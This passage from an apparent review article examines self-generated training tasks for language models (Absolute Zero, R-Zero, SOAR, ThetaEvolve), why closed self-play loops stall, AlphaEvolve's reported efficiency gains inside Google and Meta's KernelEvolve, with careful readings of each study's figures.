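$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero, so the developer has used compute on eight attempts that leave the model unchanged.

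*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) therefore ranks questions by $p(1-p)$, the score that Rutherford and colleagues used for their simulated robots. The arithmetic justifies dropping questions where $p$ is 0 or 1, but the paper acknowledges that there is little theory about which of the others are best. An earlier proof shows that the expected improvement is largest where the score is largest, but only for a simple algorithm under strong assumptions. The ranking of the remaining questions is mostly a reasonable guess.

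Many methods now use a version of this idea. *VCRL* (2025) keeps questions with highly variable rewards in a memory bank and replays them, much as PLR did with levels. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes several others, including DAPO, SRPO and POLARIS. DAPO samples questions dynamically to increase the learning signal, which takes extra time. SRPO and POLARIS drop questions that the model has come to solve every time. These methods choose among existing questions, so they can't help once the supply runs out.

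Evol-Instruct was an early attempt to enlarge the supply of training instructions. In *WizardLM* (2023), a language model rewrote a starting set of instructions, step by step, into more complex ones, which the researchers used to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA. Human raters judged the evolved instructions superior to human-written ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model reached more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's performance on 17 of 29 skills. The method is evolutionary only in a loose sense, because the rewriting raises complexity in general and doesn't adjust to what the model in training can currently do.

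### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model on coding tasks that it writes itself. Each task is built from a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might sort a list and remove duplicates, turning the input [3, 1, 3] into the output [1, 3]. In a deduction task, the model sees the program and the input and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and has to find any input that produces that output, so [1, 3] would also be accepted. In an induction task, it sees some input–output pairs and a short description, and writes a program that must also work on pairs the model hasn't seen.

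For deduction and abduction, the proposer's prompt includes a few of its own past tasks and an instruction to produce something different. Python then runs the proposed program. A task is valid if the program returns a result without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output twice. Valid tasks go into a store that supplies examples for later prompts. The researchers started the store with one program that returns its input, and they note that the model could have started without it.

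The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the solver's average success rate over several attempts:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward to tasks the solver almost never gets right, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a task solved once gets a reward of 0.875 and a task solved four times gets 0.5. The reward is close to regret on solvable levels, with an added rule that excludes tasks the solver never solves.

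They trained several open models this way and tested them on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. None of the training tasks came from the benchmarks or from any human-written problem set. The table gives average scores for versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model. "Coder" is the variant specialised for programming.

| Training | Starting model | Curated problems | Coding | Maths | Overall |
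|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | base | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| none | Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (maths) | base | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (maths) | base | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| AceCoder-Rule (code) | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | base | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

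Absolute Zero's headline result is a score of 50.4, against 48.6 for the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, but the two started from different base models. Starting from Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model, Absolute Zero reached only 46.8, less than Open-Reasoner-Zero achieved by training on 57,000 curated maths problems. Among models that started from Coder, Absolute Zero clearly beat AceCoder-Rule, but mostly because of its maths score, and AceCoder-Rule had trained only on code. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, training on curated problems again did better, scoring 20.5 against 19.2. The margins are also small, since two of the maths benchmarks have 30 questions each, and one more correct answer on either raises the overall score by almost 0.3 points.

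A 7-billion-parameter model seems able to gain roughly as much from problems it writes itself as from a good curated set. The result is still striking, especially the transfer from code to maths, where the two 7B models' scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points, compared with an average of 0.65 for the code-trained baselines. Overall gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points for the 3B Coder model to 10.2 for the 7B and 13.2 for the 14B.

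The ablations are more useful for attribution. Zhao and colleagues ran them on the base model, where the full method gained 7.0 points. When they prompted the proposer without training it, the final score was 1.4 points lower, so most of the gain remained. When they stopped showing the proposer its past tasks for deduction and abduction, the score was 3.0 points lower. Learning to propose tasks, the part closest to unsupervised environment design, therefore accounted for about a fifth of the gain, and showing the proposer its past tasks accounted for more. These aren't strict shares, because the effects of removing components needn't add up.

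### Other loops, and how much the proposer matters

Absolute Zero depends on Python to supply correct answers. R-Zero, another system from 2025, works without such a checker: the solver answers each question several times and its most common answer counts as correct. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, describe it, the proposer's reward is

$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

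minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. This peaks when half of them agree. It lets the method work on ordinary maths questions, but a model that makes the same mistake repeatedly will train on the mistake.

Two other studies found that an active proposer mattered a lot. *Tool-R0* (2026) applies self-play to tool use, where the model must call outside software correctly. Static task generation and badly calibrated difficulty both failed to provide the challenges the model needed to keep improving. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) has one model insert bugs into real software repositories and then repair them. Failed repairs become new, more complicated bugs. Training with new bugs worked better than repair-only training, which reused bugs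 from earlier rounds.

These results are consistent with the small effect in Absolute Zero. Even with an untrained proposer, the current solver kept writing new tasks throughout, whereas the repair-only model had a fixed set. This suggests that new tasks matter more than rewarding the proposer for them. But prompting alone isn't always enough. In the software study, a plain request to insert bugs led to superficial one-line changes, so the researchers had to design better ways of asking.

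### When the loop stalls

Most of these experiments were short. Wang, Li and colleagues tested longer training by running six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero, for 15 rounds each on Qwen3-4B-Base. With every method, the model improved, levelled off and then got worse. In the R-Zero run, accuracy on held-out maths problems, scored by strict exact match, peaked at 43.0 percent in round 4 and fell to 28.9 percent by round 15. The share of problems solved at least once in eight tries fell from 75.4 to 55.6 percent, and the number of distinct correct solutions per problem nearly halved.

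Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer an explanation. A closed loop can generate unlimited text without generating much that the model can still learn from. To measure the learnable part, they split the cost of describing a dataset $X$ in two. Among all models $P$ that fit within a given size and computing budget, they take the one that minimises

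$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The term $|P|$ is the length of the model's description, which represents reusable structure. The other term measures what the model still can't predict. A dataset of endlessly repeated simple sums scores low on both. Random digits score high on the second term but have almost no structure, like the television static in the definition of open-endedness. Useful training data needs a lot of structure that the learner hasn't yet learned.

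In practice, they estimate structure from how much the model's prediction errors shrink with training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model needs 5, 4 and 3 bits to encode three tokens when it first processes them, and 2 bits each after training. The estimate is (5 − 2) + (4 − 2) + (3 − 2) = 6 bits. Random digits would take about as many bits to encode after training as before, so they would score near zero.

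Liu and colleagues applied this to tasks like those in Absolute Zero. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks had much more of it than the other two types. This fits the original ablation, where removing induction tasks lowered performance by 3.0 points. Over repeated rounds of self-play, however, learnable information fluctuated wildly instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks narrowed to a few patterns. Liu and colleagues recommend passing the solver's gains back to the proposer and checker, giving the model more capacity as it improves, and having it seek outside information. They used small experiments to diagnose the stall and didn't test these remedies. They also concede that their measure is new and little validated, and that not everything learnable helps with the task.

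Wang, Li and colleagues use a signal that takes less compute. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers, then check how much worse it predicts the next round's. They stop training once the difference has stayed below a tenth of its initial value for two rounds. Across the six methods, this raised average accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3 percent, within a point of the best checkpoint chosen in hindsight. In their own method, removing the stopping rule lowered the maths score by 2.3 points, while removing the part that favours novel samples lowered it by 1.1. The signal measures novelty rather than learnability, since the small model would also predict gibberish poorly. It works only because other parts of the pipeline filter out most gibberish.

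Adding outside data raised the same method's maths score by another 2.1 points, which supports the view that a closed loop eventually runs short of information. *SCOPE* (2026) builds an outside source into the loop. The proposer and judge see a document, while the solver sees only the question and must search for the information.

Some loops keep improving for longer than others. *Tool-R0* extended training to five rounds, and its 3-billion-parameter model was still improving steadily, while smaller ones had levelled off. Five rounds is a short run, but the result agrees with Absolute Zero's larger gains in larger models. Results from 4B and 8B models don't show how soon a frontier model would stall. In the terms of Hughes and colleagues, these loops, like AdA, look open-ended only up to a horizon, which was about four rounds in the R-Zero experiment.

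### Putting search results into the weights

Evolutionary code search normally leaves the language model itself unchanged. Two projects have tried to train the model on its own searches.

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a system that trains a language model to write programs that solve puzzles from the original version of ARC-AGI. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. SOAR samples 3,000 programs per puzzle, then makes 3,000 attempts to repair promising ones. Most puzzles yield no correct program, which would leave little to train on, so SOAR relabels failed programs as correct solutions to new puzzles whose answers are the grids those programs produced. The model trains on these new puzzles and on successful repairs, and then the search starts again.

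On the public test set, a 7B model solved 14.25 percent of the puzzles with search alone and 36.25 percent after training. The largest model, with 123 billion parameters, rose from 26.25 to 45.5 percent. In an earlier comparison, the 7B model reached 19.9 percent when trained on data from its own searches and 33.0 percent when trained on pooled data from five models, four of them larger. Much of the small model's apparent self-improvement therefore came from training on other models' solutions.

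Training on more varied programs also helped. In the SOAR experiments, Pourcel and colleagues trained a 14B model on only its best programs, and it solved 34.3 percent of the training puzzles by sampling. When they replaced half of that data with its worst programs, it solved 36.5 percent. Gains still shrank over successive rounds, and the solutions to solved puzzles became more alike. The researchers suggest quality-diversity methods as a possible remedy, so SOAR is better evidence that such methods are needed than that they work.

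*ThetaEvolve* adds reinforcement learning to a loop modelled on AlphaEvolve. The model improves a program from the archive, and the new program's score becomes the reward. On the circle-packing problem, a 1.5B model averaged 2.35 with training and 2.10 without, although the untrained version had three times as many steps. An 8B model averaged 2.63598 with training and 2.63595 without. It beat AlphaEvolve's published 2.63586 in both settings, so the search produced its record and training added almost nothing. On a harder inequality, training improved the 8B model's best bound from 1.508 to 1.493 (lower is better).

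A model trained only on circle packing also searched better on problems it hadn't seen, which suggests it had learned something general about improving programs. When the researchers replaced the archive with a fixed starting program, training produced much worse results, worse even than search without training. A good solution is too far from the starting program to reach in one attempt, so the model almost never gets a useful reward. The archive supplies intermediate programs to improve on, so it works as a curriculum. This is probably the clearest experimental evidence for using an archive in language-model training, though it comes from small models and a few mathematical problems.

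### What developers disclose

All of these experiments used openly available models, most of them small. The evidence for larger commercial systems comes from developers' own technical reports, which vary a lot in detail.

DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model gives unusually specific figures for generated tasks. An automated pipeline built 1,827 environments for practising tool use, containing 4,417 tasks. An agent wrote each task together with a solution and a program to check answers, then made it harder in steps. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. These tasks were about 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 that the report lists for agent training. Another 50,000 or so were generated questions for the model to answer with a real search engine. These counts don't measure how much computing power each kind of task used, and agent training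 was only one part of the model's training. DeepSeek also reports that reinforcement learning on the generated environments alone improved results on several tool-use benchmarks, while training only on coding and search did not.

Other reports describe how problems were selected more than how they were generated. Moonshot AI wrote in January 2025 that, for Kimi k1.5, it tracked the model's success rate $s$ on each problem and sampled problems in proportion to $1-s$. This adaptive curriculum would always give an unsolvable problem the highest weight, so such problems have to be removed beforehand. Alibaba's May 2025 report on Qwen3 describes a stage of reinforcement learning that used 3,995 problems, selected in advance to be as hard as possible while still learnable for the model at that point.

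Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, from the same month, lists data generated inside the company among its training sources but does not give the amount or the method. The method could be anything from a curriculum like Absolute Zero's to plain rewriting of documents.

### What to credit to open-endedness research

Some of this work draws explicitly on earlier open-endedness research. In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues cite Hughes and colleagues as motivation, list POET and PAIRED among their predecessors and compare their proposer's reward to those in environment design. Their system also shares the main features of the older ones, since it generates tasks, adapts them to the learner and prompts for tasks unlike earlier ones. *ThetaEvolve* inherits its archive from evolutionary search through AlphaEvolve. Any reasonable account of what open-ended and quality-diversity methods have contributed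 should include both systems.

DeepSeek's environments are harder to classify. They resemble POET in that a program creates problems, makes them harder and discards those the learner can't solve. One can argue that they should count as a contribution of open-endedness research, because researchers in that field spent years showing that this kind of filtering determines whether an agent learns at all, and ideas often spread without citations. On this view, excluding them would omit the field's largest practical effect.

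The argument against counting them is stronger for most cases. Developers can see from the update rule that a question teaches the model nothing when every attempt has the same outcome, so they could decide to remove such questions without knowing the research on mazes. The idea of teaching easy material before hard is older than that research. Developers also have a commercial reason to use synthetic data, since human-written problems are expensive. Even without POET or PAIRED, they would very likely have generated tasks and filtered them by success rate, perhaps a little later. If so, the earlier work made little difference, even where the resemblance is close.

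A workable rule is to count a method if its documentation shows that it came from open-ended or quality-diversity research, or if it has a component that ordinary synthetic data and reinforcement learning lack, such as a task proposer rewarded for the learner's progress or an archive kept for its variety. This rule excludes Evol-Instruct, Qwen3's filter and DeepSeek's pipeline. The measured effects of the remaining methods come from small models.

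## Reports from deployment: AlphaEvolve inside Google

AlphaEvolve is the best-documented case of an evolutionary search method changing how a company trains a frontier model. Google uses it to improve code for its data centres, its chips and the training of Gemini, and has published figures for some of the results. These figures describe systems in daily use, whereas the experiments on self-play and archives used small models. But the figures come from Google alone, and nobody outside it can rerun the measurements.

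### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's predecessor is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024. It was built to find mathematical objects with some extreme property, such as a network with as many links as possible but no triangles. FunSearch uses a language model in an evolutionary search over short Python programs that construct such objects, whereas an ordinary search would start with a random network and change one link at a time.

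Calling a language model takes far more computation than changing one link. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain why the method can still be worthwhile. Many of the best mathematical objects can be described by short programs, while the countless mediocre ones where an ordinary search gets stuck usually can't. Searching over programs therefore skips most of the mediocre ones.

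FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from a small language model, and could only use tests that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. These limits rule out most production software. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of samples, and can test a candidate for hours on many chips at once. Unlike FunSearch, it also benefits from stronger language models.

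An early version of AlphaEvolve improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The steps below use that rule as an example of how a run works.

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes the evaluator. Here the starting program was the rule already in production, and the evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads.
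2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its archive, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The engineer can add advice or relevant papers. AlphaEvolve can also evolve the wording of the instructions, in a separate archive.
3. A language model proposes an edit, usually as a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it with. The 2025 version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
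4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and the evaluator scores the new program. Easy tests come first, so that faulty programs drop out cheaply.
5. Promising programs go into the archive with their scores, and the loop starts again.

The archive combines MAP-Elites with an island model, in which several populations evolve mostly separately, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of features for the MAP-Elites grid.

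### What Google reported in 2025

Novikov and colleagues described four engineering results in May 2025. A kernel here is a small program that carries out one low-level operation on a chip, and TPUs (tensor processing units) are Google's own AI chips.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | Compared with | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | 0.7% of fleet-wide computing resources recovered | the rule in production | Google's whole fleet |
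| Rule for dividing up matrix multiplications | 23% faster kernel, 1% less Gemini training time | a rule written by experts | Gemini training |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | unnecessary bits removed, no figure given | an already optimised circuit | an upcoming TPU |
| FlashAttention kernel on GPUs | 32% faster | code optimised by a compiler | not stated |

The scheduling problem arises because a machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, and then no further job fits. Borg, Google's cluster manager, ranks the machines that have room for a job, and AlphaEvolve evolved the ranking rule. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine the score

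$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. The two fractions add up to 2 when $c = m$ and to more otherwise, so the rule favours machines on which the job uses up processors and memory at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, and three machines have room.

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | $c$ | $m$ | Score |
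|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| C | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Machine B ranks last because the job would take half its free cores and leave 72 gigabytes that few later jobs could use. C ranks above A because it has more room.

Google tested the rule on recent workloads not used in the search, then deployed it across the fleet, where measurements agreed with the simulator. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2025 that the rule had been in production for more than a year. This makes the 0.7 percent the best supported of the four results. It is less clear how much capacity Google would have recovered without AlphaEvolve. Google preferred it to deep reinforcement learning, partly because the evolved rule performed better and partly because engineers could read and debug it, but the white paper gives no figure for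 deep reinforcement learning. The rule also balances ordinary processors and memory, so the recovered capacity may do little for training Gemini, which uses specialised chips.

The kernel result directly concerns the training of a frontier model. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, and the kernel splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, or tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and many details of the compiler. Engineers can search for a good size every time the shape changes, which interrupts research, or write a general rule by hand, which takes months. AlphaEvolve evolved a general rule instead. Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half of them in the search and kept the other half for testing. A bad rule could make the kernel slow but couldn't make its answers wrong, because the rule only decides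 how to divide up the work.

The 23 percent is an improvement over the hand-written rule. We can't tell from it how the evolved rule compares with a separate search for each shape, which might find even better sizes but take longer.

The circuit improvement added much less. AlphaEvolve removed bits that the circuit didn't need, and TPU designers checked and accepted the change. But Novikov and colleagues report that software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the chip would apparently have had it anyway, and AlphaEvolve only found it earlier.

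FlashAttention is a fast implementation of attention, the central operation in Transformers. AlphaEvolve sped it up by editing its compiler-generated code, which engineers rarely touch by hand. Google's announcement gives the speed-up as "up to" 32.5 percent. AlphaEvolve also sped up the surrounding steps by 15 percent. Human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The gain is in inference, not training, and applies to one configuration of one model running on GPUs. Google reports that the scheduling and tiling rules are in production, but doesn't specifically say that the FlashAttention change is.

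Google reported all these figures itself, and outsiders can't check savings inside its fleet the way *CodeEvolve*'s developers could check some of AlphaEvolve's mathematics. *CodeEvolve* matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. The four results here are also selected successes. Google hasn't disclosed how many engineering problems AlphaEvolve failed to improve, whereas Georgiev and colleagues tried 67 mathematics problems and reported the failures along with the records. The average gain per attempt could therefore be much smaller than these four results suggest.

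Still, there is no good reason to dismiss the 1 percent figure. It is modest for a number meant to impress, and the white paper also discloses the fact that makes the chip result look weak. Google could easily measure a change in running time because it had access to the real training system. The main uncertainty is how much the company would have gained without AlphaEvolve.

### How much 1 percent is worth

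A kernel can only save time on its own share of the work. If the kernel takes a fraction $f$ of training time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the fraction of total time saved is

$$s = f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.187\,f.$$

Setting $s$ to 0.01 gives $f \approx 0.053$, so the kernel took about 5.3 percent of Gemini's training time, which is also the most that speeding it up could have saved. If "23 percent faster" means that the running time fell by 23 percent, the share was about 4.3 percent. Both estimates are rough, because the 23 percent is an average and training may use some matrix shapes much more than others.

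Another way to judge the size is to ask how long the field would normally take to make the same improvement. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the factor at about 6 in December 2025. If the factor is $g$, a saving of $s$ corresponds to

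$$d = 365 \times \frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-s)\big)}{\ln g} \text{ days}$$

of progress.

| Saving in training time | At 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the reported gain) | 3.3 days | 2.0 days |
| 5.3% (if the kernel took no time at all) | 18 days | 11 days |
| 9.6% (ten separate gains of 1%) | 33 days | 20 days |

The published saving of 1 percent was equivalent to two or three days of progress. Rounding alone makes this estimate uncertain, because any true saving between 0.5 and 1.5 percent would round to 1 percent, and that range is equivalent to 1.7 to 5 days at the slower rate.

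The conversion also equates two kinds of saving. Algorithmic progress in the strict sense reduces the computation a model needs to reach the same performance. A faster kernel does the same amount of computation in less time. Both free up chip time for a developer with a fixed number of chips, but the saving from a faster kernel is additional to algorithmic progress.

The calculation leaves out the engineers' time. The white paper says AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising the kernel from several months to days, while Google's announcement, published at the same time, says from weeks to days. Either saving could be worth more than the 1 percent if those engineers were scarce and had other improvements to make. Neither document says how long it took to write the evaluator or check the results. Georgiev and colleagues needed a few hours at most, on average, to set up a mathematical problem,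 but the specialists in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent months working out what to ask for.

AlphaEvolve's contribution also depends on how soon engineers would have found an equally good rule by hand. If they would have found it three months later, the contribution would be 1 percent of the training done in those three months, plus the engineers' time. If they would never have found it, the contribution would last as long as Google used that kernel. Google's figures don't show which is closer to the truth. The published ablations of AlphaEvolve, which test how much its evolutionary part contributes, cover only mathematical problems.

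### The 2026 update and public release

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published an update on AlphaEvolve's first year. Google now uses it regularly in designing TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. A change to Spanner, Google's large distributed database, reduced the extra data written to storage by 20 percent. The update also describes a circuit that went into the next generation of TPUs, which Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, calls "counterintuitive yet efficient". The update gives no figure for the circuit's effect on speed, power or area, and it is unclear whether this is the circuit from 2025.

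The size of one of the new gains depends heavily on the baseline. According to the update, AlphaEvolve gave Google ideas for compiler optimisation that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9 percent. Google slides published by LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project, describe what is probably the same work, a rule for deciding when the compiler should replace a function call with a copy of the function's code. AlphaEvolve's rule made programs 8.79 percent smaller on average across more than ten production applications. A neural network trained for the same decision had already achieved 8.52 percent, so the gain over that network is about a quarter of a percentage point. The evolved rule also has the advantage of being ordinary readable code, about 15 times shorter than the implementation it was compared with.

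The update contains no new figure for Gemini's training time. Google Cloud had repeated the 23 percent and 1 percent figures when offering AlphaEvolve to businesses, but they come from the same measurement and add no evidence. The update mentions work on neural-network components and on generating synthetic data, both of which could affect what a model can do, but it doesn't quantify either or link them to a particular Gemini model. Google has also contributed to safety by applying AlphaEvolve to detecting misuse of its models.

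Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) describe the release in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. They explain that a customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The evaluator runs on the customer's own computers and sends only scores back to Google.

The largest training gain in the post comes from Klarna, a payments company. AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the speed at which one of Klarna's largest training pipelines processed data, while the model's quality improved. Klarna's engineers credit architecture changes they wouldn't have tried themselves.

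Klarna's doubling of training speed halves the training time for the same data, compared with Google's reduction of 1 percent. Google's gain was probably smaller because its specialists had already spent years removing waste from Gemini's training, while Klarna's pipeline had more left to remove. Large gains at ordinary companies therefore don't imply similar gains at the frontier. The Klarna figure also comes from a customer testimonial in a promotional post, which doesn't describe how well tuned the old pipeline was. Headline numbers in this material tend to be the best ones. For example, the May update gave an accuracy gain of 10 percent for the advertising company WPP, but the July post gave 5 to 10 percent "across different use cases".

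InfoQ (2026), a software trade publication, quotes a software engineer who wondered in an online discussion how AlphaEvolve would cope with ordinary business software, where success is hard to define. Novikov and colleagues accept a version of this limit, since they restrict AlphaEvolve to problems that a machine can grade. Training infrastructure suits the method unusually well, because a machine can check new code's output against the old code's and measure how fast it runs.

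### Similar systems at Meta and Google

Meta has built a system for the same kind of work. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes how a language model writes kernels for the models that rank advertisements. Meta runs these models on chips from NVIDIA and AMD as well as its own MTIA chips, and each combination of operation and chip may need a separate kernel. For a candidate that gives correct answers, the score is

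$$\frac{\text{running time of the standard PyTorch version}}{\text{running time of the candidate}},$$

and a candidate that fails gets zero. PyTorch is a widely used machine-learning library. The system stores its attempts as a tree and chooses which to develop further. It can simply take the best one, balance promising attempts against neglected ones, or keep a varied population as an evolutionary algorithm does. The language model also receives the chip's documentation and measurements of where the last attempt lost time.

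Meta's engineering blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that the new kernels raised the number of requests an advertising model called Andromeda could handle on NVIDIA chips by more than 60 percent. The old version already used heavily optimised kernels. With the new ones, Meta could serve the same traffic with nearly two-fifths fewer chips. Another advertising model trained more than 25 percent faster on Meta's own chips. Meta also reports that the search takes hours, while experts needed weeks.

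Single generated kernels run 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions, but the gain depends on the baseline and the task. For example, one kernel computes a convolution, which slides a small filter along a sequence of a user's past actions. On a large batch of data, it was 2.3 times as fast as PyTorch's direct version, but only 1.6 times as fast as a workaround that engineers commonly use. On the largest matrices in the same comparison, it took twice as long as the workaround.

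A test on six basic operations gives some idea of what the search adds. The language model first made ten independent attempts, then 40 more in which it could see how earlier attempts had performed. In the later phase, the speed of computing cosines rose from 2.8 to 3.05 times the PyTorch baseline, so most of the gain came from plain sampling. Addition rose from 0.64 to 0.70, still slower than PyTorch, and two other operations hardly changed. The later phase also had four times as many attempts, so even its small improvements may not be due to the feedback.

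KernelEvolve is good evidence for automated search over kernels, but weaker evidence that quality-diversity methods have improved frontier AI. Its production figures are for advertising models, not a general-purpose frontier system. Meta also tested kernels for its language model Llama 3.1 8B and got speed-ups of 3.3 and 4.6 times, but those figures apply only to parts of a small model from 2024. Evolutionary search is one of the system's three strategies, and the blog post doesn't attribute the production gains to any of them.

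Google also has MaxKernel, a system separate from AlphaEvolve. Voss (2026), in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x*, reports that it made eight production kernels 2.32 times as fast on average as versions written by people. The effect on training depends on how much of the total time those kernels take. If they took 5.3 percent, the share estimated for AlphaEvolve's kernel, the speed-up would save 3 percent of training time.

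### Whether efficiency amounts to capability

These deployments made existing computations run faster or use fewer resources, but none gave a frontier model a documented new ability. One could conclude that open-ended and quality-diversity methods have so far added nothing to frontier capabilities.

That conclusion is too strong, because a developer can use the saved computing power for more training or experiments. Gemini also generates AlphaEvolve's proposals, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models. Faster training can therefore lead to a better search tool, which finds further savings. Google's kernel is a real but small example of the first half of this loop.

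The dispute is over how quickly such gains add up. In a three-month training run, a 1 percent gain saves less than a day. Shortening the run by a month would take about 40 successive gains of 1 percent. These can't all come from one kernel, because each kernel's contribution is limited by its share of the work, so the search would have to keep finding improvements in other parts of the system. AlphaEvolve's spread from scheduling to caches, compilers and chip design suggests there are many places to look, though most of these affect Google's general infrastructure more than Gemini's training.

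Gains can also disappear when the hardware changes. Meta notes that a kernel tuned for one generation of a chip performs poorly on the next, and its engineers expect a new generation every 12 to 18 months. Some of the yearly savings therefore only replace earlier ones that no longer apply. This limits how much the savings accumulate, but it also makes automated search more valuable, because a company can retune its kernels for every new chip without months of expert labour.

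Meta has also trained smaller language models on the records of its kernel searches, with measured speed as the reward. This puts the results of a search into a model's weights, as *ThetaEvolve* did for mathematical problems. The resulting models are specialized for writing kernels, and Meta gives no figures for how much they improved.

The gains have been in efficiency partly because of how AlphaEvolve tests candidates. It can use around 100 hours of computing time on each one, which is plenty for timing a kernel but far too little for training a frontier model to see whether a new design makes it more capable. A search for such designs would have to test them on small models and rely on the improvement carrying over to large ones. Google's reports on AlphaEvolve don't describe a design found this way that went into Gemini.

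## Ablation and replay studies: what produces the gains in evolutionary code search

A gain in evolutionary code search can come from the archive, the language model, tuning a few numbers, a quirk of the evaluator or the people who set up the problem. Google's figures for AlphaEvolve don't separate these possibilities. With open-source systems, though, researchers can record whole searches and rerun them with one part changed.

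### What 121 recorded searches contain

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 searches in a dataset called EvoTrace. They used four open-source frameworks: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX (which changes its own search strategy during a run) and GEPA (in which a language model writes lessons from earlier attempts). Of the 16 tasks, six were mathematical and ten came from AtCoder programming contests. Five language models proposed the edits, and each run had 100 iterations. EvoTrace stores every program, prompt and score, so the researchers could use companion software, EvoReplay, to return to any point in a search and change something.

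The chain of parents from a run's best program back to its starting program had a median length of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest tasks, so most iterations went into branches that didn't lead to the best program. Exploration normally produces some unused branches, and the chain leaves out programs that contributed only by appearing in a prompt as examples. Still, these chains are short for a method whose advocates stress long series of stepping stones.

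Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort the edits into nine overlapping types. Changes to numerical settings were the most common. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm were rarer, but their odds of improving the score were about 1.5 times those of other edits. Edits that added or removed a software library had 3.6 times the odds of other edits, but that figure comes from 104 edits, and this was the only type for which the model's labels failed a check against a human's.

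The searches also repeated themselves. In the median run, about 30 percent of added lines brought back something deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five iterations before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. One run kept switching a setting from 0.99992 to another value and back. The paper's main text describes these lines as exact copies, but according to its appendix, the figure also includes lines with a changed number and lines that differ only in comments or spacing. The share of exact copies must therefore be below 30 percent. Some of the repetition may come from the format of the edits. On one contest task, 20 percent of changed lines restored an old line with a new number when the model proposed small edits, compared with 2 percent when it rewrote the whole program.

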